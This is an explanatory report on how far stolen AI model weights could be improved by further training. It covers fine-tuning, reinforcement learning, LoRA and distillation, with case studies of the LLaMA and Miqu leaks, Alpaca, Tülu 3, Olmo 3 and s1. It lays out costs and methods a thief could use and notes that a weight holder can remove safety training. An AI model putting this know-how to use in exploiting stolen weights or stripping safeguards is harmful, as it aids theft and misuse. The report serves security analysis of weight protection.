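# What further training can add to stolen AI model weights

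## What a copied model contains and how it can be trained further

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that its developer set by training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to the running model. Other developers publish theirs as open-weight models that anyone can download. Someone who copied a closed model's weights could run the model and train it further with matching software, just as someone who downloaded an open-weight model can.

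Running a copy gives a thief the model as it was when it was stolen. Further training could make it better at mathematics, programming or some narrower task, perhaps with far less computing power than the developer used to train the original. How much it can improve depends on what the file contains and what resources the thief has.

### How a developer makes a model

The software around a model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers of simple units. The weights are the strengths of the connections between the units, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The model then produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

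On disk, a model's weights are large tables of numbers called matrices. VentureBeat reported in late 2023 that Anthropic kept the weights of its Claude model in one terabyte-sized file. At two bytes per number, a common format, a terabyte holds about 500 billion weights.

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. Their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. If the router picks 4 of a layer's 64 experts, the experts do a sixteenth of the arithmetic they would do if all 64 were used. An MoE model's size is therefore given both as its total parameters (learned numbers) and as its active parameters, which are those used for any single token. The number of active parameters determines the arithmetic per token, but every expert still takes up memory. Training the model takes more memory than running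 it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer starts from random weights and feeds the network a huge amount of text. At each position, the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but can only continue text. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because questions often appear in lists like that.

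Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good replies and becomes an assistant that answers questions. Later stages improve its answers and teach it to reason at length. Lambert's textbook describes how much post-training has grown. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the early pattern, was trained on about 10,000 instruction examples and then on human judgements of its replies. Tülu 3, which the non-profit institute Ai2 published in 2024, was trained on about a million examples and a million pairs of better and worse replies, then briefly on problems with checkable answers. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then merging them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs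 of others. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra were each distilled from more than ten specialists.

In the traditional picture, most of the money and chips go into pretraining, and a thief pays for none of it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. This makes it more plausible that someone could improve a copied model cheaply, but only up to a point, because the developer of a frontier model has already used the same methods.

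### What the file leaves out

A thief who has copied a model's weights needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), names two prerequisites. These are computing power and the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. In practice, running the model also involves a few small components, such as the tokenizer, which maps text to numbered tokens, and the chat template, which marks where the user's words end and the model's begin. Publishers of open models normally supply both.

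Training is more demanding. A weights file contains neither the text and worked examples used to train the model nor the verifiers, which are programs, tests or grading models that score attempts at a task. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data ran to more than ten terabytes. A verifier for a mathematics problem might be a script that compares the final answer with the known one, while a verifier for a programming task might be a set of tests that the code must pass. The thief also has to find or write training code that can spread a very large model over many chips and keep them all busy. According to Lambert's textbook, practice-based training takes a far larger investment in infrastructure than instruction tuning does.

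Further training also requires staff, which Lambert and his former Ai2 colleague Finbarr Timbers treated as a hard constraint in *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 Interconnects podcast. Lambert recalled that post-training Olmo 3, Ai2's open reasoning model, pushed the limits of what the institute could organise. Ai2 is a professional laboratory and had built the model itself, but its team kept a simpler recipe than the frontier laboratories use, partly because it could not expand its organisation to match theirs.

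Of these missing pieces, training examples and software are easier to obtain than good tasks with reliable verifiers. Models such as GPT-4o wrote most of Tülu 3's million instruction examples, so a thief who holds a frontier model can use it to write good examples. Free training software also exists.

### Competing claims about the value of a copy

The argument for treating weights as an AI developer's most valuable asset began with how little it costs to use them. According to VentureBeat's summary of a 2023 interim report by RAND researchers, a malicious actor with the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. RAND's 2024 report cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. At half a cent per thousand, a billion tokens cost $5,000, and $78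 million would buy more than 15 trillion. These prices are from the GPT-4 era, and models that reason at length now use many more tokens per task, but the gap is wide enough to absorb much of that increase.

In an interview, Sella Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, said that an attacker who had the weights would still need some computing power, knowledge of the architecture and some skill in machine learning (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. Both Nevo and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* note that someone who has the weights can also undo the model's safety training.

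More recent publications make even stronger claims. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that theft lets an adversary bypass the underlying research entirely and could erase years of technological advantage. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe a frontier weights file as "immediate, deployable capability" because its holder can run and fine-tune the model without further investment in research and development. A stolen training recipe, they write, is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

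That contrast seems too sharp for fine-tuning. RAND's price comparison is hard to dispute for running a model as it is. But to improve a model, somebody has to collect examples or tasks, get the training code working and find out which settings help, which is at least a little research and development. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves write that post-training methods are cheap and simple enough for small teams, or even individuals, to amplify publicly available base models. Experiments on public models can test how little work is needed.

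Dave Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and by his own account hasty post, that the weights reveal a model's architecture "but not much else", so a thief would learn little about how to build the next one. He also doubts that a copy would fetch much money. A thief who sold public access would struggle to match the original company's prices, because the company has more chips and economies of scale. And if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, a buyer gains little by paying for a stolen one. However, he sees decent value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and he suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the company's technical secrets as well.

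This disagreement is partly about what the stolen model would be used for. Nevo's main worry is that someone will do something terrible with it, and that danger hardly depends on whether a better model appears a few months later. Nevo accepts that obsolescence matters more in competition between countries, but adds that a theft might still give the attacker years of advantage. Banerjee's argument about resale depends on the copy quickly becoming outdated. Further training matters to both positions because a holder who can keep improving a copy slows its decline, and one who can specialise it may get something the developer never offered for sale.

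### Training on examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train a model further. The trainer collects requests paired with good replies and adjusts the weights until the model gives those replies a high probability. Instruction tuning is one use of SFT, but the replies can equally be worked solutions in mathematics or chemistry.

For a request x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

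L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each term depends on the probability the model gave the next token of the good reply, given the request and the part of the reply before it. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. After each batch of examples, the training code calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step that way.

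This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that trainers usually count only the reply's tokens. Trainers can also go back to plain text prediction on a large body of writing from one field, which is called continued pretraining.

Training a model to imitate examples improves it only if the examples are better than what it already produces. A small model can copy a stronger one, and this often works well. But distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. A thief who holds one of the strongest models in the world has few teachers available. The thief could use examples written by human experts, or sample many replies from the stolen model and train it on only the best, which requires a way to judge the replies.

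### Training on attempts

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. It might be a few pages of reasoning and an answer for a mathematics problem, or an hour of reading files, editing code and running tests for a programming task. An RL environment consists of the task, the tools, the verifier and the sealed-off computer on which the model works.

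A popular family of training methods compares several of the model's attempts at the same task. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the best-known one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should do, which doubles the memory the model takes up. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of the group of attempts.

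Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one problem and two are correct. The verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the group mean is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each score gives the advantage:

- for each of the two correct attempts, 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- for each of the six wrong attempts, 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The training code then changes the weights to increase the average of advantage times log-probability over all eight attempts. This pushes the probability of tokens in the correct attempts up strongly and the probability of tokens in the wrong attempts down more weakly.

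A toy model with a single weight, θ, shows both pushes at work. Let it choose the right method with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.25 when θ is −1.10. Raising θ slightly changes the log-probability of a right choice at the rate 1 − p, or 0.75, and that of a wrong choice at the rate −p, or −0.25. The average push on θ is therefore

(2 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.1875

With a step size of 1, chosen for easy arithmetic, θ rises to −0.91, and a quarter of that increase comes from the failures. The chance of success rises from 25% to about 28.7%.

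GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Here the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58. Trainers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to preserve the model's existing abilities.

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. To use RL, a thief therefore needs tasks that the model can solve some of the time. The thief also needs a verifier that is hard to pass without sound reasoning, because a lucky guess receives the same +0.75 as a sound proof, and training reinforces any false step in a successful attempt along with the rest of it. For someone who already holds a frontier model, RL's main attraction over imitation is that it needs no stronger teacher.

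### Training a small part of the model

SFT and RL can both adjust every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes either one cheaper by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices instead.

Take one weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and uses

W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA is the same size as W, so the two can be added together, but B and A contain only 65,536 numbers each. The trainer adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is one in 128, or about 0.8%. The 16 is the rank, and the trainer picks it; at rank 64 the share would be about 3%. B usually starts out as all zeros, so that training begins from exactly the original model. When training ends, the trainer can add BA into W for good or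 keep the small matrices as a separate file.

LoRA saves memory because ordinary training stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts, and LoRA needs them only for B and A. The chips still have to hold W and compute with it, so a huge model still needs much more memory and computation than a small one. LoRA also limits the correction to W to at most 16 independent directions, however long training lasts. That may be enough for a new style of answer or a habit of longer reasoning, but too few for a large body of new knowledge.

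### Open-weight models as stand-ins

There is very little direct evidence on stolen models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. RAND's 2024 report identifies at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Open-weight models are useful evidence about stolen ones because a team that downloads one starts from much the same position as a thief. It has the finished weights but usually lacks the original data, verifiers and staff. Such teams are common because adapting a model is much easier than training one from scratch. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded in July 2024 that customising released weights typically takes far less technical knowledge, money and computing power, and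 it expected the difference to grow.

A stolen frontier model would still differ from a downloaded one in ways that affect how far the public results carry over:

- It may be stronger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at about a year. A stronger model solves more hard tasks some of the time, which gives RL more to work with, but it has less to gain from easy ones.
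- It may be larger. Many of the cheapest public experiments use models with a few billion parameters, and a method that fits on a handful of chips at that size may need a data centre at the frontier.
- It comes without documentation. Publishers of open models normally supply working code, the chat template and often a technical report, and other users find and fix the bugs. A thief has to reconstruct what is missing, probably in secret.
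- Its developer has already post-trained it heavily. Public experiments often start from a base model or a lightly trained one, where a short run can produce a dramatic gain. After ten specialists and a merger, the easy gains may be gone, and careless training can damage abilities that took the developer months to build.

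## LLaMA and Miqu: leaked weights and instruction tuning

Meta's LLaMA leaked as a base model, so anyone who obtained it still had all the post-training to do. Mistral's Miqu leaked as a working assistant, so further training had to improve on what the company had already done. Nearly all the measured results of further training come from LLaMA, and the best-documented ones come from university groups not known to have used the leaked copy.

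### The two leaks

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, as the security news site CyberScoop reported.

About ten days later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a Stanford group's version of the 7-billion-parameter model that followed instructions. The group barred commercial use, as LLaMA's licence required, and held back the tuned weights while it asked Meta for guidance. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article of the time, contrasts this restraint with the bad actors who would use the leaked copy. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) described a chatbot built by researchers at several universities, who released its weights for non-commercial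 use under the same licence but did not say how they had obtained LLaMA. Hobbyists could easily get the leaked files, but there is no good record of who trained the model further or what they gained.

The licence made little technical difference. The Stanford group published its examples and its training code, so a person with the leaked weights could have repeated its training run for less than $100.

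Miqu appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The file contained an old, watermarked model that Mistral had quantised, rounding its weights to save memory. According to The Decoder, Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight successor to LLaMA, so Miqu was already the product of further training on another company's weights.

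Senku 70B, a fine-tuned version of Miqu, is the clearest public case of someone training a leaked model. Its maker started from a copy in which Miqu's rounded weights had been converted back to a longer number format, which cannot restore the lost precision. The model card, Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, reports only a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model reads the emotions of characters in a dialogue. Miqu had scored 84.5, according to XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*, a digest of chat-room discussions. A gap of 0.4 points between two people's test runs is too small to count as an improvement. The card doesn't list the training data or the cost.

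### Turning LLaMA into an assistant

LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to answer requests. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, the programmer Simon Willison called this the model's biggest weakness. The hard part of instruction tuning is usually collecting the requests and good replies, and in 2023 researchers found several ways to do this cheaply.

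The Stanford group began with 175 pairs written by people. It gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions, and used that model to generate 52,000 new pairs. The Vicuna team collected conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, trained a third model, Guanaco, on crowd-sourced conversations whose collection rules forbade the use of GPT models.

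| | Alpaca 7B | Vicuna 13B | Guanaco 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 52,000 | about 70,000 | about 9,000 |
| Hardware | 8 A100 chips for 3 hours | 8 A100 chips for a day | one 48 GB chip for a day |
| Cost | under $500 for data, under $100 for training | about $300 for training | about $50 for training, if the chip rents for $2 an hour |
| Result | 90 wins to 89 against text-davinci-003 | 92% of ChatGPT's score | 99.3% of ChatGPT's score |

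According to LMSYS, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took 82,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one training chip running for one hour). Alpaca's training run took 24 GPU-hours, about 1/3,400 as many. Vicuna's took about 190 GPU-hours, compared with 135,000 to pretrain the larger LLaMA model it was built on.

The evaluations were much weaker than the headline results suggest. Alpaca's five student authors judged it themselves, comparing answers without knowing which model had written them. For Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 give answers to 80 questions a score out of ten. LMSYS called the exercise non-scientific and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics or code. Guanaco's 99.3% comes from the same 80 questions, with a margin of error of 4.4 points either way. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first in its prompt, so the 99.3% is an average of 96.7% of ChatGPT's score in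 one order and 101.9% in the other. On 953 crowd-sourced questions, ChatGPT was very slightly ahead.

### Training a compressed model

The method used to train the Guanaco chatbot has outlasted the chatbot itself. Ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA needs more than 780 GB of GPU memory, or 12 bytes per weight. Dettmers and colleagues reduced this to less than 48 GB by combining LoRA with rounding the frozen weights to very low precision.

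In a simple version of the rounding, the computer stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits into four bits. If the largest weight in a block is 0.80, the scale is 7 / 0.80 = 8.75. A weight of 0.30 becomes 0.30 × 8.75 = 2.6, which rounds to 3. Dividing by the scale again gives 3 / 8.75 = 0.34, a large error for one weight. QLoRA reduces the errors by giving each block of 64 weights its own scale and by spacing the 16 possible values more closely near zero, where most weights lie.

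At four bits each, 65 billion weights take up 32.5 GB. The software expands a matrix to 16 bits only to multiply with it, and adjusts only LoRA's small added matrices, which stay at 16 bits throughout. After tuning, compressed LLaMA models of four sizes averaged 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 53.0% for uncompressed models tuned the same way.

Engineers were still using the method in late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, describes a 30-billion-parameter model that in this form takes up about 18 GB of a chip's 80 GB of memory. The result also matters for a leak like Miqu's, because a thief who gets only a compressed file can still train it.

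### Whether the models gained ability or style

High ratings from judges did not show whether the tuned models knew more than LLaMA did. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations from the web. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's own, and rated roughly 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

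The results were different on tests with fixed answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations also brought little or no improvement on MMLU or programming problems, whereas a larger base model did better on all three.

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%. ChatGPT itself did so only 83% of the time when sampled again, so the imitator had almost matched it on this measure. One imitator's answer to a technical question had the same structure as ChatGPT's, an overview followed by a list and a summary, but was completely wrong.

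Narrow training worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten real pairs. Training a LLaMA model on these alone raised its Natural Questions score from 20 to 27. Some of that gain may come from learning to give short answers in the format the test requires, since 6,000 questions can hardly cover the facts needed to answer it.

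Guanaco's scores fit the same pattern. LLaMA 65B scored 63.4% on MMLU before tuning and 62.2% after being tuned into Guanaco. When Dettmers and colleagues instead tuned it on FLAN v2, a large collection of conventional language tasks, it scored 63.9% on MMLU, but as a chatbot it reached only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score, 51 percentage points below Guanaco.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, and that light fine-tuning mainly trains it to use knowledge it already has. Their experiments covered small models and mostly short conversational replies. They did not test reinforcement learning or training on long worked solutions, which later gave better results in mathematics.

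### Recipes with every stage published

Teams that want to post-train a base model can now follow far more complete recipes than those used for the 2023 chatbots. Tülu 3 is especially relevant to weight theft because Ai2 started from base models that Meta had also post-trained. Comparing the two sets of assistants shows how close an outside team can come to the developer's own work.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained Llama 3.1 in three stages at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies to the same request. DPO raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, measured against the model's starting point, and needs no separate grading model. The third was a short stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.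 At the largest size, the average score on Ai2's tests was 77.5 after the first stage, 79.6 after the second and 80.7 after the third. Meta's own assistant scored 79.0, so Ai2's model overtook it only after the second stage.

At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 across twelve measures and Meta's version averaged 74.1. The whole lead comes from two of the measures, a set of safety tests and a chat benchmark on which an automated judge picks the better reply. On the other ten, Meta's version is ahead by an average of 0.3 points. An outside team with good data had roughly matched the developer but had not found much extra ability in the base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 then adapted the recipe to its own base models.

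Ai2 published more for Olmo 3, releasing the data, code and intermediate weights for every stage from pretraining onward. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, each trained as a direct assistant called Instruct and as a reasoning model called Think. The computing figures below for the 32-billion-parameter version come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), and the prices use the $2 per GPU-hour assumed in *Olmo 3*.

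| Stage | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 1,050,000 | $2.1 million |
| Continued pretraining, including long documents | about 300 billion | 52,600 | $105,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples (two runs, merged) | 22 billion per run | 18,100 | $36,000 |
| Instruct only: supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 billion | 647 | $1,300 |
| Instruct only: DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.6 billion in reinforcement learning | 6,500 | $13,000 |
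| Think only: DPO and reinforcement learning | 18.7 billion in reinforcement learning | 96,600 | $193,000 |

Both versions were trained on the reasoning examples, so post-training the Instruct model took about 25,000 GPU-hours ($50,000, or 2.4% of the pretraining cost).

These figures cover only the runs that worked. Morrison and colleagues found that more than 91% of the computing in every post-training stage went on experiments, failed runs and the search for good settings. With those included, post-training for both model sizes took about 1.8 million GPU-hours, more than the final pretraining run of the larger model. Ai2 also used 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different and slower type of chip, to generate synthetic training data and filter tasks for reinforcement learning.

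Someone who follows the recipe gets the data free and avoids many dead ends. Ettinger and colleagues had to run post-training stages several times, because theory gives little guidance and developers have to find the best settings again for each base model. Post-training took 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the first 32-billion-parameter Think model.

Ai2 added to this public stock in March 2026 with Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model with a more efficient architecture, and in October with Olmo-core 3, free software for training large mixture-of-experts models. The software would be more useful than Olmo Hybrid to someone holding a stolen frontier model, if the stolen model also uses a mixture-of-experts design.

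### What instruction tuning would be worth to a thief

Instruction tuning would be very valuable to a thief who took a base model. The models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 picked up its conversational style, but their base models were weaker than ChatGPT's. Someone who steals a frontier base model already has the expensive part and lacks only the style. Gudibande and colleagues thought imitation was highly effective for anyone who already had a powerful base model and wanted to avoid paying for examples.

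Public examples would probably be enough for a first version, even though weaker models wrote many of them, because they mainly show the model what an answer looks like. Computing costs would rise with the number of active parameters. With ten times as many, Olmo's $50,000 might become $500,000, not counting the search for settings and the overheads of a larger cluster.

The thief would then have a competent chatbot, but by 2026 that is some way short of a frontier product. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter assistant scored 4.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a model of the same size, scored 80.6%. The base model had improved, but the newer model had also been trained to reason at length, which takes most of the post-training budget.

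A thief who took a finished assistant would gain little from another round of general instruction tuning and could easily make the assistant worse. The developer has already done this tuning, probably with better examples than the thief can find. Broad imitation of a stronger model lowered LLaMA's factual score, and Senku did no measurably better than Miqu. A few thousand examples could still teach the assistant a house style, an unusual document format or a narrow task that the developer ignored.

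Improving a finished model's general ability takes a different kind of training. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, reported gains of more than 5 points on AIME problems and more than 20 on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

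## s1: reasoning from a thousand worked solutions

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. They try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. OpenAI made the technique famous in September 2024 with o1-preview, but disclosed little about its method beyond large-scale reinforcement learning. In *s1*, published four months later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got similar scores in competition mathematics with supervised fine-tuning alone. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Alibaba that did not reason this way. The final training run took 26 minutes and used 1,000 problems with long solutions written by a Google model.

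### Choosing the problems

The team began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Most were competition mathematics, with some science olympiads and university exams mixed in. For each question, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace (the full chain of working) and an answer. The team then cut the pool in stages:

- Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581.
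- Two Qwen models, including the one the team planned to train, attempted the questions. The team dropped any question that either model solved, which left 24,496 hard ones.
- The team picked a subject at random, then a question within it, favouring long traces as a sign of difficulty. It repeated this until it had 1,000 questions from about 50 subjects, including 384 from sources it trusted without further filtering.

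A grading model marked only 53.6% of the final thousand solutions as correct. The team kept the wrong ones without correcting them because it wanted to teach the process of reasoning more than the answers.

### What training and extra thinking added

The team tested the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, on 500 other competition problems (MATH500) and on 198 PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). All scores are percentages.

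| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Trained on the chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Trained on the chosen 1,000 and made to think longer | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Trained on 1,000 random questions | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Trained on all 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

To make the model think longer, the team's software blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it recounted and found three. Adding the word four times raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems. The gains had levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. On MATH500, the trick made almost no difference.

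Training therefore accounted for most of the improvement, raising the number of AIME problems solved from eight to fifteen. The comparison between training sets is less certain. The model trained on all 59,000 examples solved one more AIME problem than the one trained on the chosen thousand, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 percentage points worse to 20 points better. The model trained on the random thousand solved four fewer than the one trained on the chosen thousand, but on GPQA its disadvantage was within the margin of error.

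### What the headline cost leaves out

The final run used 7 GPU-hours, or $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. Preparing the data took much more compute. Gemini's traces for the whole pool averaged about 3,600 tokens each and totaled about 210 million tokens, of which about 2% ended up in the training set. To find the hard questions, the two Qwen models made about 100,000 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them. The comparison run on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as the final run.

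Experiments and failed runs come on top, and as with Olmo 3 they can use far more computing than the final run.

The starting model cost more than everything else combined. Pretraining Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters like s1's starting model, took about 150,000 times as many GPU-hours as s1's final training run. Google had also paid to develop the model that wrote the solutions.

A later team gets much of this for free, because Muennighoff and colleagues published their questions, solutions and code. A thief also gets the starting model for free, but the model that wrote the solutions is harder to replace.

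### Sky-T1 and LIMO

Two other teams trained the same Qwen model at about the same time. NovaSky, a group at Berkeley, trained *Sky-T1* on solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from human experts and several models, including DeepSeek R1.

| | s1 | Sky-T1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 17,000 | 817 |
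| Final run | 7 GPU-hours, about $14 | 152 GPU-hours, about $450 | no figure given |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 16.7 → 43.3 | 16.5 → 57.1 |
| MATH500 | 84.0 → 92.6 | 76.2 → 82.4 | 79.4 → 94.8 |
| GPQA | 49.0 → 56.6 | 45.5 → 56.8 | 48.0 → 66.7 |

The three teams started from identical weights, yet their "before" scores on AIME differ by ten points. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16. With only 30 problems, these choices matter a lot, so the gains within each column mean more than comparisons across columns.

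Sky-T1's $450 covers renting eight chips for 19 hours, but not having QwQ write the solutions and GPT-4o-mini tidy them up. For LIMO, Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and ran strong reasoning models repeatedly on those that passed a first filter. That search probably cost far more than training on the 817 problems they kept.

The same 817 examples helped an older model much less. Qwen1.5-32B, which Alibaba had pretrained on less mathematics, and of lower quality, scored only 10.0% on AIME after the same training. Ye and colleagues concluded that the ability comes from pretraining and that a few good examples draw it out. Muennighoff and colleagues explain s1 the same way. This explanation fits the evidence, though Qwen2.5 may also have seen some of the test problems during pretraining.

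### Whether the examples must be well chosen

Later experiments support the claim that a small set is enough, but they cast doubt on the need to choose it carefully. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on random samples of Ai2's reasoning examples. Going through 400 examples 128 times beat going through 51,200 examples once, by 12 to 26 points depending on the test. Part of the reason is that repetition taught the models to end their answers. After one pass over the large set, the model finished only 24% of its answers before reaching the length limit, while models that had made 32 passes finished about 89%.

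*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows even more plainly that selection can make little difference. A quarter of the pool, picked for well-structured reasoning, gave an average score of 69.5%. A random quarter gave 69.0%, and the whole pool gave 69.5%. Where selection does help, it doesn't have to take much human effort. In *AIR*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) selected examples from s1's own pool automatically and got results about as good as those from the hand-curated thousand.

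More data still helps a team that has the resources to train on it properly. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000, but eight passes over all 20,000 did better still. Small models seem to need the extra data most. NovaSky saw only modest gains at 7 and 14 billion parameters. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on 1.2 million examples and raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 8% to 53%, well above what the same model scored after training on the s1 or LIMO sets. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to find their recipe.

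A thief with a large model therefore doesn't need a large or very carefully curated dataset to change how the model reasons. But in all these projects, the solutions came mainly from a model that already reasoned well.

### The missing teacher

A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's solutions to the same 1,000 questions with new ones from DeepSeek R1 and repeated the training. The score on the 2025 AIME, held after s1 came out, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The questions, starting model and training procedure stayed the same, so the improvement came from R1's solutions.

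The student models mostly scored below their teachers on AIME 2024. Even with extra thinking, s1 scored 56.7%, compared with 60.0% for its teacher, Gemini. Sky-T1 scored 43.3%, and its teacher, QwQ, scored 50.0%. These training runs cheaply passed on an ability that another developer had already paid to create. A thief who holds the strongest model has no such teacher, and would have to train the model on its own attempts or the work of human experts.

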